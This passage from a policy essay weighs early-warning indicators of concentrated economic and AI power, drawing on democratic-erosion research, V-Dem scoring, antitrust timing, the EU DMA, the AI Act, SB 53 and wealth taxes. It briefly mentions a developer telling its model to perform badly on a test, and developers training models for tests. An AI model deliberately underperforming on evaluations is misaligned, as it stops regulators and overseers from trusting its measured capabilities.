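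Erosion was under way in about 9 percent of all the country-years, so the predicted risk for the United States was about average. In 2015, this model alone would have given no particular reason to worry about the United States, even though Rau and Stokes count it among the countries that eroded. The Gini also changes slowly, so it is more useful for predicting where erosion might happen than when.

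A warning has to come before erosion starts, but Rau and Stokes's main model counts every year of a spell of erosion. The blog post *Economics and/or politics?* (2025) reanalyses their cases using only the year in which each spell began. It finds 23 starts in about 2,200 country-years, which is roughly 1 percent a year, or 5 percent over five years. The base rate in the worked example is therefore realistic. Erosion started in 2.9 percent of presidential systems a year and 0.35 percent of parliamentary ones. Inequality still predicted erosion after the blogger allowed for this difference.

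### Do wealth shares do any better?

Rau and Stokes also tried the shares of income and wealth held by the top 1 percent, the top 10 percent and the bottom half. The results all went in the same direction. Wealth was slightly more predictive than income, and the top 1 percent's share of wealth was the most predictive, though only marginally. *Rising Wealth Inequality and Democratic Backsliding across U.S. States*, a preprint comparing the fifty states, finds that democracy scores fell where wealth inequality rose. The link was strongest for the shares of the top 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent. Neither study examines a group as small as Zucman's 19 households.

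Other researchers have reached different conclusions about whether inequality harms democracy. Jia (2024) studied 140 countries from 1970 to 2020 and found that wealth inequality harmed democracy while income inequality had no significant effect. The blog post *Does inequality undermine democracy?* reports nearly the opposite. In its simple comparison of countries, income inequality went with weaker democracy, but the top 1 percent's wealth share had no significant relationship with it. Its analysis of countries over time found mixed results and tiny effects. Ansell and Samuels (2018) found no clear evidence that inequality lowers the quality of democracy. They note that Brazil became more equal in the 2000s without becoming more democratic, while Turkey's democracy declined with no apparent change in inequality. Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon (2025), in *Inequality, income, and democracy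 in perspective*, call the existing findings "mixed and inconsistent".

These researchers probably disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Rau and Stokes count power grabs by elected leaders since 1995, while most of the others use average democracy scores, often over a longer period. Inequality could make power grabs more likely without changing average scores much. But none of these studies can rule out that something else causes both inequality and democratic erosion.

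This research also concerns a different danger from the one that worries Amodei. Rau and Stokes argue that inequality leaves voters resentful and polarised, so they elect or tolerate a leader who attacks institutions. In Amodei's scenario, the owners of AI gain control because they no longer need the voters. A high Gini might warn of the first danger but not the second. Rau and Stokes also say in *Reply to Fiscella* (2025) that inequality doesn't fully explain the recent wave of democratic erosion.

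### How V-Dem dates a decline

A test of early warning also needs a date for the harm. The most widely used dates come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from over 4,200 scholars and other experts. V-Dem combines some of these ratings into an electoral democracy index from 0 to 1. *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) dataset* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020) defines an episode of decline as one that begins with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year and reaches a total fall of at least 0.10. The episode normally ends if the country recovers sharply or goes five years without another one-year fall of at least 0.01.

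Suppose a country's V-Dem score falls by 0.02 a year from 2020. V-Dem classifies the country as in decline only after the fifth fall, in 2024, but then back-dates the start to 2020. An indicator that moved in 2021 would look a year late in the finished data, even though it moved three years before V-Dem could classify the decline. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries in decline in 2025 and says the number could rise as later data arrive.

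Democracy can also decline too fast for a yearly measure to give early warning. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that the US score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which also covers checks on the government, fell by 24 percent in one year. Nord and colleagues write that countries in the current global wave of democratic decline have typically taken about a decade to fall that far.

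These scores rest on expert judgement, which Little and Meng (2023) question in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. They looked at more objective signs, such as how well governing parties do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy. Experts might be too gloomy, or leaders might have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in the objective signs.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the first explanation on 334 V-Dem experts. They asked roughly half the experts to think about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country. This group's average rating was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The same prompt did make experts significantly gloomier about their country's restaurants, by 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues conclude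 that global pessimism is unlikely to explain the decline in the scores. That is reasonable, but the experiment can't rule out an effect on democracy ratings as large as the one on restaurants.

### Growth against response time

Even an accurate indicator warns too late if what it measures grows faster than a government can act. A share that starts at 2 percent and doubles every year reaches 64 percent in five years. The federal case against Standard Oil took almost that long from suit to dissolution.

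The highest threshold that still leaves enough time is:

threshold = level to prevent ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(response time in years)

The table applies this to a government that wants to stop a company before it holds half of a country's AI compute.

| Growth of the company's share | One-year response | Five-year response | Ten-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 48% | 39% | 31% |
| One third a year | 38% | 12% | 2.8% |
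| Doubling every year | 25% | 1.6% | 0.05% |

A government can wait until the danger is obvious if a company's share of compute grows slowly. But if that share doubles every year and the government needs five years to respond, it would have to act when the company has only 1.6 percent. Delays in the data add to the response time, so at this growth rate, figures that arrive six months late lower the share at which the government must act by almost 30 percent.

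Standard Oil's share of the oil industry grew from about 4 to 90 percent in a decade, an average increase of 37 percent a year. To stop it at half the market with a five-year lawsuit, the government would have had to sue around 1873, when Standard had about 10 percent. Judge Hand later thought even 33 percent was certainly not a monopoly.

Very low thresholds again produce false alarms, because many companies reach 1.6 percent of a market and few go on to dominate it. Growth also usually slows, as it did after Berle and Means extrapolated the rise of 200 corporations. A rule could require both a minimum share and two or three years of rapid growth, but waiting for those years leaves less time to respond. Acting faster helps more. If the share doubles every year, cutting the response time from five years to one raises the workable threshold sixteenfold.

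The credit gap often warns bank regulators two or three years before a crisis. This leaves them time to act, since they usually give banks up to a year to build up extra capital. The same amount of warning would be far less useful to a government that could respond only with a ten-year lawsuit.

### Few cases, and people with reasons to hide

Drehmann studied 33 crises, and Rau and Stokes studied 23 spells of erosion, but there are only a handful of well-documented cases of dominant companies that the American government eventually restrained. Even if an indicator had given good warning in all four cases compared earlier (Standard Oil, AT&T, Microsoft and Google), its true hit rate could be as low as 40 percent, the lower end of a standard 95 percent confidence interval. We also can't use those cases to estimate how often it would give false alarms, because they don't come from a list that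 included harmless companies.

With so few cases, it's easy to find an indicator that fits by luck. A useless indicator that goes off half the time has a one in 16 chance of catching all four cases. If researchers try 20 such indicators, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one catches all four. The best protection is to publish the indicator and its threshold, then test them on new cases, but this may take decades.

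A measure can also stop working once rules depend on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when officials use it for control. The Basel Committee worried about this when it recommended counting all credit in Basel III, because a rule based on bank loans might have encouraged banks to move lending elsewhere in the financial system. If a law restricted companies that owned over a quarter of a country's AI compute, a company near the limit could rent chips instead of buying them. A billionaire near a wealth threshold could move shares into a foundation and keep the voting rights. A developer could change what it counts as research "led" by AI, or tell its model to do badly on a test.

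Some of the most useful data are private, and those with the most to hide decide whether to publish them. In the worked example, suppose half of the dangerous actors conceal their data and none of the safe ones do. The indicator then catches 20 dangerous cases instead of 40, and only 10 percent of its alarms are right. Unlike the safe actors in this example, real companies often keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of danger. A developer that suddenly stopped publishing a figure it had released for years would deserve more suspicion.

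### How the measures compare

Nobody has properly tested most of these measures as warnings of entrenchment, so the ratings below are judgements. Lead time means how long before entrenchment a measure would probably change or a danger would be visible.

| Measure | Lead time | Availability | False alarms | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fortune relative to GDP, government spending or typical incomes | Short: Rockefeller's peaked after Standard's market share | Good for listed companies: share prices are public | Many: share prices swing | Medium: owners can give shares away and keep control |
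| Top wealth shares | Short: wealth may follow power | Fair: estimates differ by method | Many: stock booms raise them | Medium: the rich can hide assets offshore |
| Income Gini | Long but vague: it changes slowly | Good: most democracies have estimates | Many: most unequal democracies don't erode | Low: it covers everyone |
| Market shares, C4 and HHI | Medium: Standard's share rose decades before its break-up | Fair: product-level data are patchy | Many: better products raise them | High: companies can argue for a wider market |
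| Largest companies' share of all corporate assets | Long but vague: it has risen for a century | Fair: tax statistics arrive late | Many: it rises without clear harm | Low: it covers the whole economy |
| Markups | Medium: profits can fund later influence | Poor: marginal costs are private | Many: inventions raise them | Medium: companies can reclassify costs |
| Voting rights and power over directors | Long: founders often secure them early | Good for listed companies: they must disclose them | Many: most founder-run companies are harmless | Medium: side agreements can stay secret |
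| Ownership networks and shared directors | Medium: ties can come before joint action | Fair: databases miss private deals | Many: ties don't prove coordination | Medium: holding companies can hide owners |
| Donations and lobbying | Short: the attempt at influence has begun | Good in the US: the law requires reports | Many: big spenders often lose | High: donors can use groups that hide their names |
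| Media owners' share of attention | Medium: ownership comes before any slant | Poor: it needs detailed audience surveys | Many: owners may not interfere | Low: the data come from audiences |
| Whose preferences become policy | None: it needs past decisions | Poor: studies take years | Some: groups often agree | Low: laws are public |
| Disagreement between rich and middle class | Medium: opinions can split before laws change | Fair: polls miss the very rich | Many: disagreement isn't domination | Low: independent pollsters can ask |
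| Loss to a country if AI investment halved | Medium: dependence comes before concessions | Fair: it needs economic modelling | Some: dependent governments can still refuse | Medium: companies can exaggerate threats to leave |
| Ownership of AI compute | Medium: chips come before products | Fair: outsiders estimate it | Some: owners rent chips to rivals | High: companies can rent instead |
| Compute that each frontier developer uses | Long: it can shift before ownership or profits | Poor: estimates are partial | Some: rapid growth may stop | Medium: partners can hold the contracts |
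| Supply-chain chokepoints | Long but static: ASML is already at 100% | Good: the main suppliers are known | Many: chokepoint companies depend on others | Low: chip factories are hard to hide |
| Capability lead among public models | Medium: a lead comes before market power | Good: outsiders can run tests | Many: results vary by test | Medium: developers can train for tests |
| Gap between secret and public models | Long: it could reveal exclusive access | Very poor: outsiders can't test secret models | Some: developers test all models before release | High: developers control access |
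| Share of AI research that AI does | Long: it rises before a rapid lead | Poor: companies choose what to publish | Some: rivals may automate as fast | High: companies write the definitions |
| Price of a fixed level of capability | Medium: a stalled fall may show weak competition | Good: prices are public | Some: chip shortages also raise prices | Medium: companies can sell at a loss |
| Government dependence on one AI supplier | Long: exposure exists before any seizure | Fair for civilian agencies, poor for armies: contracts can be secret | Many: dependence is usually harmless | Medium: subcontractors can hide the real supplier |
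| Labour share | Short: employers must replace workers first | Good: it appears quarterly | Many: prices and markups move it | Low: it covers the whole economy |
| Share of government revenue from work | Very short: it barely moved as the labour share fell | Good: governments publish accounts | Some: tax reforms change it | Medium: governments choose what to tax |
| Refusals needed to stop an agency or army | Long: it rises before anyone abuses it | Poor: armies keep staffing needs secret | Some: efficient agencies need fewer staff | High: agencies estimate their own needs |
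| Output lost per striker | Short: it needs an actual strike | Poor: large strikes are rare | Some: losses vary with demand | Medium: both sides can exaggerate |
| Hiring of young workers | Medium: hiring stops before dismissals start | Good: payroll companies have the records | Some: ordinary slumps reduce hiring | Low: it covers many employers |
| AI's success at paid work and the cost of replacing an hour of labour | Long: ability comes before widespread use | Fair: tests cover few jobs | Many: employers may adopt slowly | Medium: developers can train for tests |
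| Human hours needed to build machinery | Medium: it falls before machines can build themselves | Very poor: nobody publishes it regularly | Some: ordinary automation lowers it | Low: it covers whole supply chains |
| V-Dem's democracy scores | Very short: decline has already begun | Good: they are free and yearly | Some: experts can be wrong | Medium: leaders can use subtler methods |

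## Which thresholds and reports could turn a measure into action?

A few laws already attach duties to measures like these. The most relevant for AI companies are the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Each sets numerical thresholds in advance, so regulators don't have to win a lawsuit before the duties begin.

### The gatekeeper tests

The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose services are an important route between businesses and their customers. It covers a fixed list of services, including search engines, app stores, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests:

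| What the company must have | How the law measures it |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion of EU revenue in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year, and the same service in at least three member states |
| An important gateway | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

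Of all the tests in the three laws, the last comes closest to measuring entrenchment. It is still a weak proxy, because a service can keep 45 million users for three years just by being good.

A gatekeeper has six months to comply. Foo reports in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules* that its duties include limiting how much it favours its own products, working with rivals' services, and letting customers take their data elsewhere. A gatekeeper must also tell the Commission before it buys another digital company, however small. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue, or 20 percent for a repeat offence. After several breaches, the Commission can order a company to sell part of its business.

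The penalties so far have been much milder. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission had designated seven companies for 23 services and opened seven cases over suspected breaches. Two cases had ended in fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Apple's was less than 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue. The review credits the law with improvements, such as more than 40 companies using new tools for transferring people's data, but the Commission is evaluating its own work.

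Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services are the two largest in the EU, but they fell below the law's numerical thresholds. Cloud companies sell mostly to businesses, so they have few users by the law's count even when millions of people visit websites that run on their servers. The European Commission can still designate a company below the thresholds if other evidence shows that it meets the law's three underlying conditions. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) argues that customers find it expensive to switch and that both companies have far outspent their competitors. It adds that businesses now often choose a cloud for its AI tools and partnerships, so the two companies keep much of the new demand that AI creates.

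The Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers on 8 December 2026, its first such designation for cloud computing, according to 界面新闻's *欧盟将亚马逊和微软的云服务列为“守门人”规则监管对象* (2026). The companies have until June 2027 to comply, about 19 months after the investigation began. If a company's market share doubled every year, a government that took 19 months to respond would have to start when the share was about 17 percent to stop it from reaching half. A five-year lawsuit would have to start at 1.6 percent. This comparison makes the DMA look more effective than it is, because its duties change how a gatekeeper behaves without capping its share. The 19 months also leave out the more than three years between the Commission's first proposal, in December 2020, and the first duties.

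The European Commission has not yet designated any AI chatbot as a gatekeeper service in its own right. Its *DMA Review* leaves the criteria for designation unchanged but says that the Commission will consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants. ChatGPT probably has enough European users to meet the user threshold, so its designation depends largely on whether it counts as a virtual assistant. The DMA already applies to AI features in a designated service such as Google Search. In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify how Google must let rival AI services work with Android and how it must share its search data.

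### Counting calculations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

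California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations and puts heavier duties on developers whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

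The DMA addresses power, but only over markets. A developer could comply with both AI laws and still gain a dangerous amount of power, because those laws address safety. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, crimes committed by an AI system or a loss of control. The EU's code of practice requires developers who sign it to assess four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

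Compute thresholds would also make poor measures of power, because they are fixed amounts, while a developer's power depends on how it compares with its rivals. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a data centre the size of Colossus 1, with the equivalent of 300,000 such chips, could reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in about ten days. One developer might train a model with 10²⁸ calculations while its rivals used just over 10²⁶, and all of them would have passed the threshold. A warning about power would need a ratio, such as whether one developer's largest training run is ten times the size of the next developer's.

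SB 53's revenue test spares small companies from paperwork, but it would also let a rich developer avoid the heavier duties, including the reports on internal use, if it trained a secret model and sold nothing. Anyone who fears exclusive access would find such a developer especially worrying.

### An index of AI power

The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would cover far more than any of these laws. It starts with four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society, which includes the general public. For each pair of groups, it would describe the power that one has over the other, using categories adapted from Dahl:

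- Bases are Dahl's resources, such as compute, money or the right to pass laws.
- Means are the ways it uses them, such as funding research or suing a company.
- Scope is the set of the other group's actions that it can affect.
- Degree is Dahl's difference in probability, recorded for each action.

The index would also record what one group would lose by exercising the power and what the other would lose by refusing. Four groups have 12 one-way relationships, so with six features each, the index would need at least 72 entries. If it listed ten technology companies separately, it would have 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries. Many of these would be guesses, because degree is as hard to observe here as in Dahl's formula.

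The index's designers want experts from all four groups to choose the indicators using the anonymous Delphi method that Saeri and colleagues used. The first round would ask what the index should capture, and later rounds would cover the groups, indicators and data sources until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters more than usual because some participants would depend on others for jobs or funding.

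The index is so far only a conceptual framework, the first of ten steps in the handbook for composite indices that its designers are following. They haven't chosen indicators, collected data or set weights, so the index can't be used to warn of anything yet.

Its designers hope it will attract attention as the Human Development Index did for living standards. A single number might do that, but it can also hide what matters. Suppose one company scores 90 out of 100 for compute and 10 for political influence, while another scores 50 for both:

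| Way of combining the scores | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 30 | 50 |
| Highest score | 90 | 50 |

The first company can tie, lose or win depending on the formula, and we can't determine from the data which formula is right. The designers know about this problem and plan to publish each relationship alongside any total, which would be much more useful to a regulator. A total could still help interest the public, but legal duties should depend on its components, because a company can't sensibly respond to an order to reduce its power score.

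### Who could collect the missing data?

A register of large compute clusters would be the easiest to build. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the location and capacity of any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ calculations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department could run a new register in the United States, and the Commission's AI Office could run one in the EU. It would have to list each cluster's main users as well as its owner, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Officials could check the entries against chipmakers' sales records and electricity bills. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses roughly 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The government could publish each company's share of compute while keeping the exact locations secret for security.

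Reports on unreleased models are harder to check. California's emergency services office already receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but developers don't have to include how far their best internal model is ahead of their public one. A report designed to reveal power would include that gap, measured on a fixed set of tests, along with the number of people with access to the internal model and the share of the company's compute it uses. Government institutes that test AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could repeat some of the tests if developers gave them access. Employees would be the main check on whether a company had left a model out of its report, so protecting whistleblowers matters as much as what the report has to include.

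Anyone with over $100 million could report to the tax authority each year what they own, what they owe, and which shares they can vote through trusts and foundations. The tax authority could check these reports against share registers, bank records and sales of similar private companies. Norway already publishes every taxpayer's income and taxable wealth. A less intrusive system would keep individual returns confidential and publish only totals, though outsiders would then have to trust the tax authority. Information on voting rights would be useful even if the valuations were inaccurate, because a founder's control doesn't depend on the share price.

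### Matching the response to the measure

Many disputes about concentrated power are partly about which problem a remedy is supposed to solve.

| If this measure is high | A possible response | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Market share, where two large companies want to merge | Stricter merger limits | Companies that grow without buying rivals |
| Customers' cost of switching | Access rules like the DMA's | The founder's votes and fortune |
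| Largest fortunes relative to GDP | A minimum tax on wealth | Voting control |
| One group's control of frontier AI | Public or shared ownership | The power of whoever votes the public's shares |
| A few donors' share of campaign money | Limits on political spending | Ownership of news outlets |

Zucman proposes a minimum tax of 2 percent a year on the wealth of people with more than $100 million. It works as a top-up:

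extra tax = 2% of wealth − tax already paid

Someone with $1 billion who had paid $5 million in income tax would owe another $15 million, while someone with the same wealth who had paid $20 million would owe nothing more. Zucman argues for this tax on grounds of equality before the law, revenue and democracy, and estimates that it would raise £15 billion a year in the UK.

It would be much better at raising money than at reducing concentration. Suppose the world's richest 0.0001 percent, whose wealth rose from 3 to 17 percent of world GDP between 1987 and 2026, had paid an extra 2 percent every year and nothing else had changed:

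17% × 0.98³⁹ ≈ 7.7% of world GDP

Their share would still have more than doubled. The revenue is also limited, since two percent of the Forbes 400's $6.6 trillion is $132 billion, less than a fifth of what the US government would lose if workers' share of income fell by ten percentage points.

The tax would do even less to limit control. If a founder owned 42 percent of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and sold 2 percent of the holding every year to pay the tax, the founder would have 28 percent of the equity after 20 years. But the founder's share of the votes would fall only from 88 percent to about 80 percent. Governments worried about control would have to limit extra votes directly, for example by making them expire after ten years.

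Even a modest tax on the rich provokes strong resistance. The House of Lords blocked the British government's 1909 budget, which included a supertax on about 10,000 people. A 1911 law ended the dispute by removing the Lords' veto over such bills. France's National Assembly passed a version of Zucman's tax in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it. Californians voted down a one-off wealth tax in November 2026.

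The Paris Manifesto, *Against the international oligarchy*, which Zucman and more than 100 other researchers launched on 21 November 2026, supports a minimum tax on the very rich and calls for stronger protection of the media from their owners and an "international and deprivatized" model of ownership for AI companies. Many well-known economists signed it, including Daron Acemoglu, Esther Duflo and Joseph Stiglitz. The organisers presented it at the Paris Summit Against International Oligarchy, where one session made the case that societies built up the knowledge behind AI together and should therefore have a say in who owns it. The manifesto doesn't explain how the new ownership would work. A fund of non-voting shares would spread the profits but leave the founders in charge, while a fund with a majority of the votes would transfer control to whoever ran it. SB 53 takes a smaller step by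 planning a public computing cluster for researchers, which depends on state funding.

Limits on political spending would curb influence more directly than a tax. Canada caps an individual's yearly donations to a party at less than C$2,000. The United States can't easily copy this, because the Supreme Court treats independent spending on elections as protected speech. A cap on donations to candidates would therefore not have stopped most of Musk's $486 million. Matching small donations with public money is more realistic. New York City adds up to $8 for every dollar of a small local donation, which gives candidates another way to pay for a campaign.

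### Could acting on a warning make things worse?

Acting can reduce innovation. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for months after their American launch and blamed the DMA. A wealth tax could also reduce the reward for founding a company. If a fortune earned 7.5 percent a year after inflation, a 2 percent annual tax would take more than a quarter of the return. The founder of an unprofitable company worth $200 million on paper might owe $4 million a year and have no cash to pay it. Governments could accept shares instead, or wait until the founder sold some.

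After AT&T was broken up, patents rose in the fields where it had been active. This supports the case for intervention because it shows that weakening a dominant company can increase innovation. But AT&T's competitors had been waiting to enter its markets, so weakening a leading AI company that already faces strong rivals may not have the same effect.

Regulators can also draw the line in the wrong place. *Clouded Judgment*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues that the Commission's case against Amazon and Microsoft confuses being large with being a gatekeeper. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* argues instead that the two companies lock customers in and overcharge them. The dispute is partly factual, since ICLE is right if many customers leave each year at little cost, and the Commission is right if hardly any can afford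 to leave. In another paper, ICLE warns that tailor-made rules become outdated quickly as AI changes how people find and buy things online. The cloud decision supports that warning, because a service the Commission considers essential fell outside the original numerical thresholds. But it also shows the value of letting regulators look beyond the thresholds, even though this makes the decision slower and less predictable.

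The most serious objection for AI safety is that weakening the leading developer could intensify a race. A developer four months ahead can spend up to four months on extra safety tests without losing its lead, but it would lose that time if regulators helped its rivals catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, and so can letting teams know how capable their rivals are. The second finding is a reason to send reports on unreleased models to a regulator in confidence instead of publishing them. The risk of a race isn't a strong argument against limiting power in general, because safety rules that bind every developer would reduce what each could gain by skipping precautions. A leader with no close rival might also use its lead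 to entrench itself instead of running more tests.

Finally, the government might keep the power it takes from companies. A president with a compute register would know which data centres to seize, and one who controlled a public AI company could use it against opponents. Heads of state are among the people most able to carry out an AI-enabled coup, so moving frontier AI from a company to a government could increase the risk. Foreign regulators offer some protection because the companies' home government doesn't control them, but they also face pressure. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) notes that the EU's cloud decision risked angering Washington.

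Governments could reduce this danger by dividing the new powers among several bodies. Any seizure of compute could require a court's approval, and reports on secret models could go to legislatures as well as ministers. International ownership might help in the same way. A government with 51 percent of an AI company's votes would have complete control, but if five governments held 20 percent each, any decision would need three of them. However, if the five couldn't agree, the managers would run the company as they liked, a problem Berle and Means saw in companies with thousands of small shareholders.
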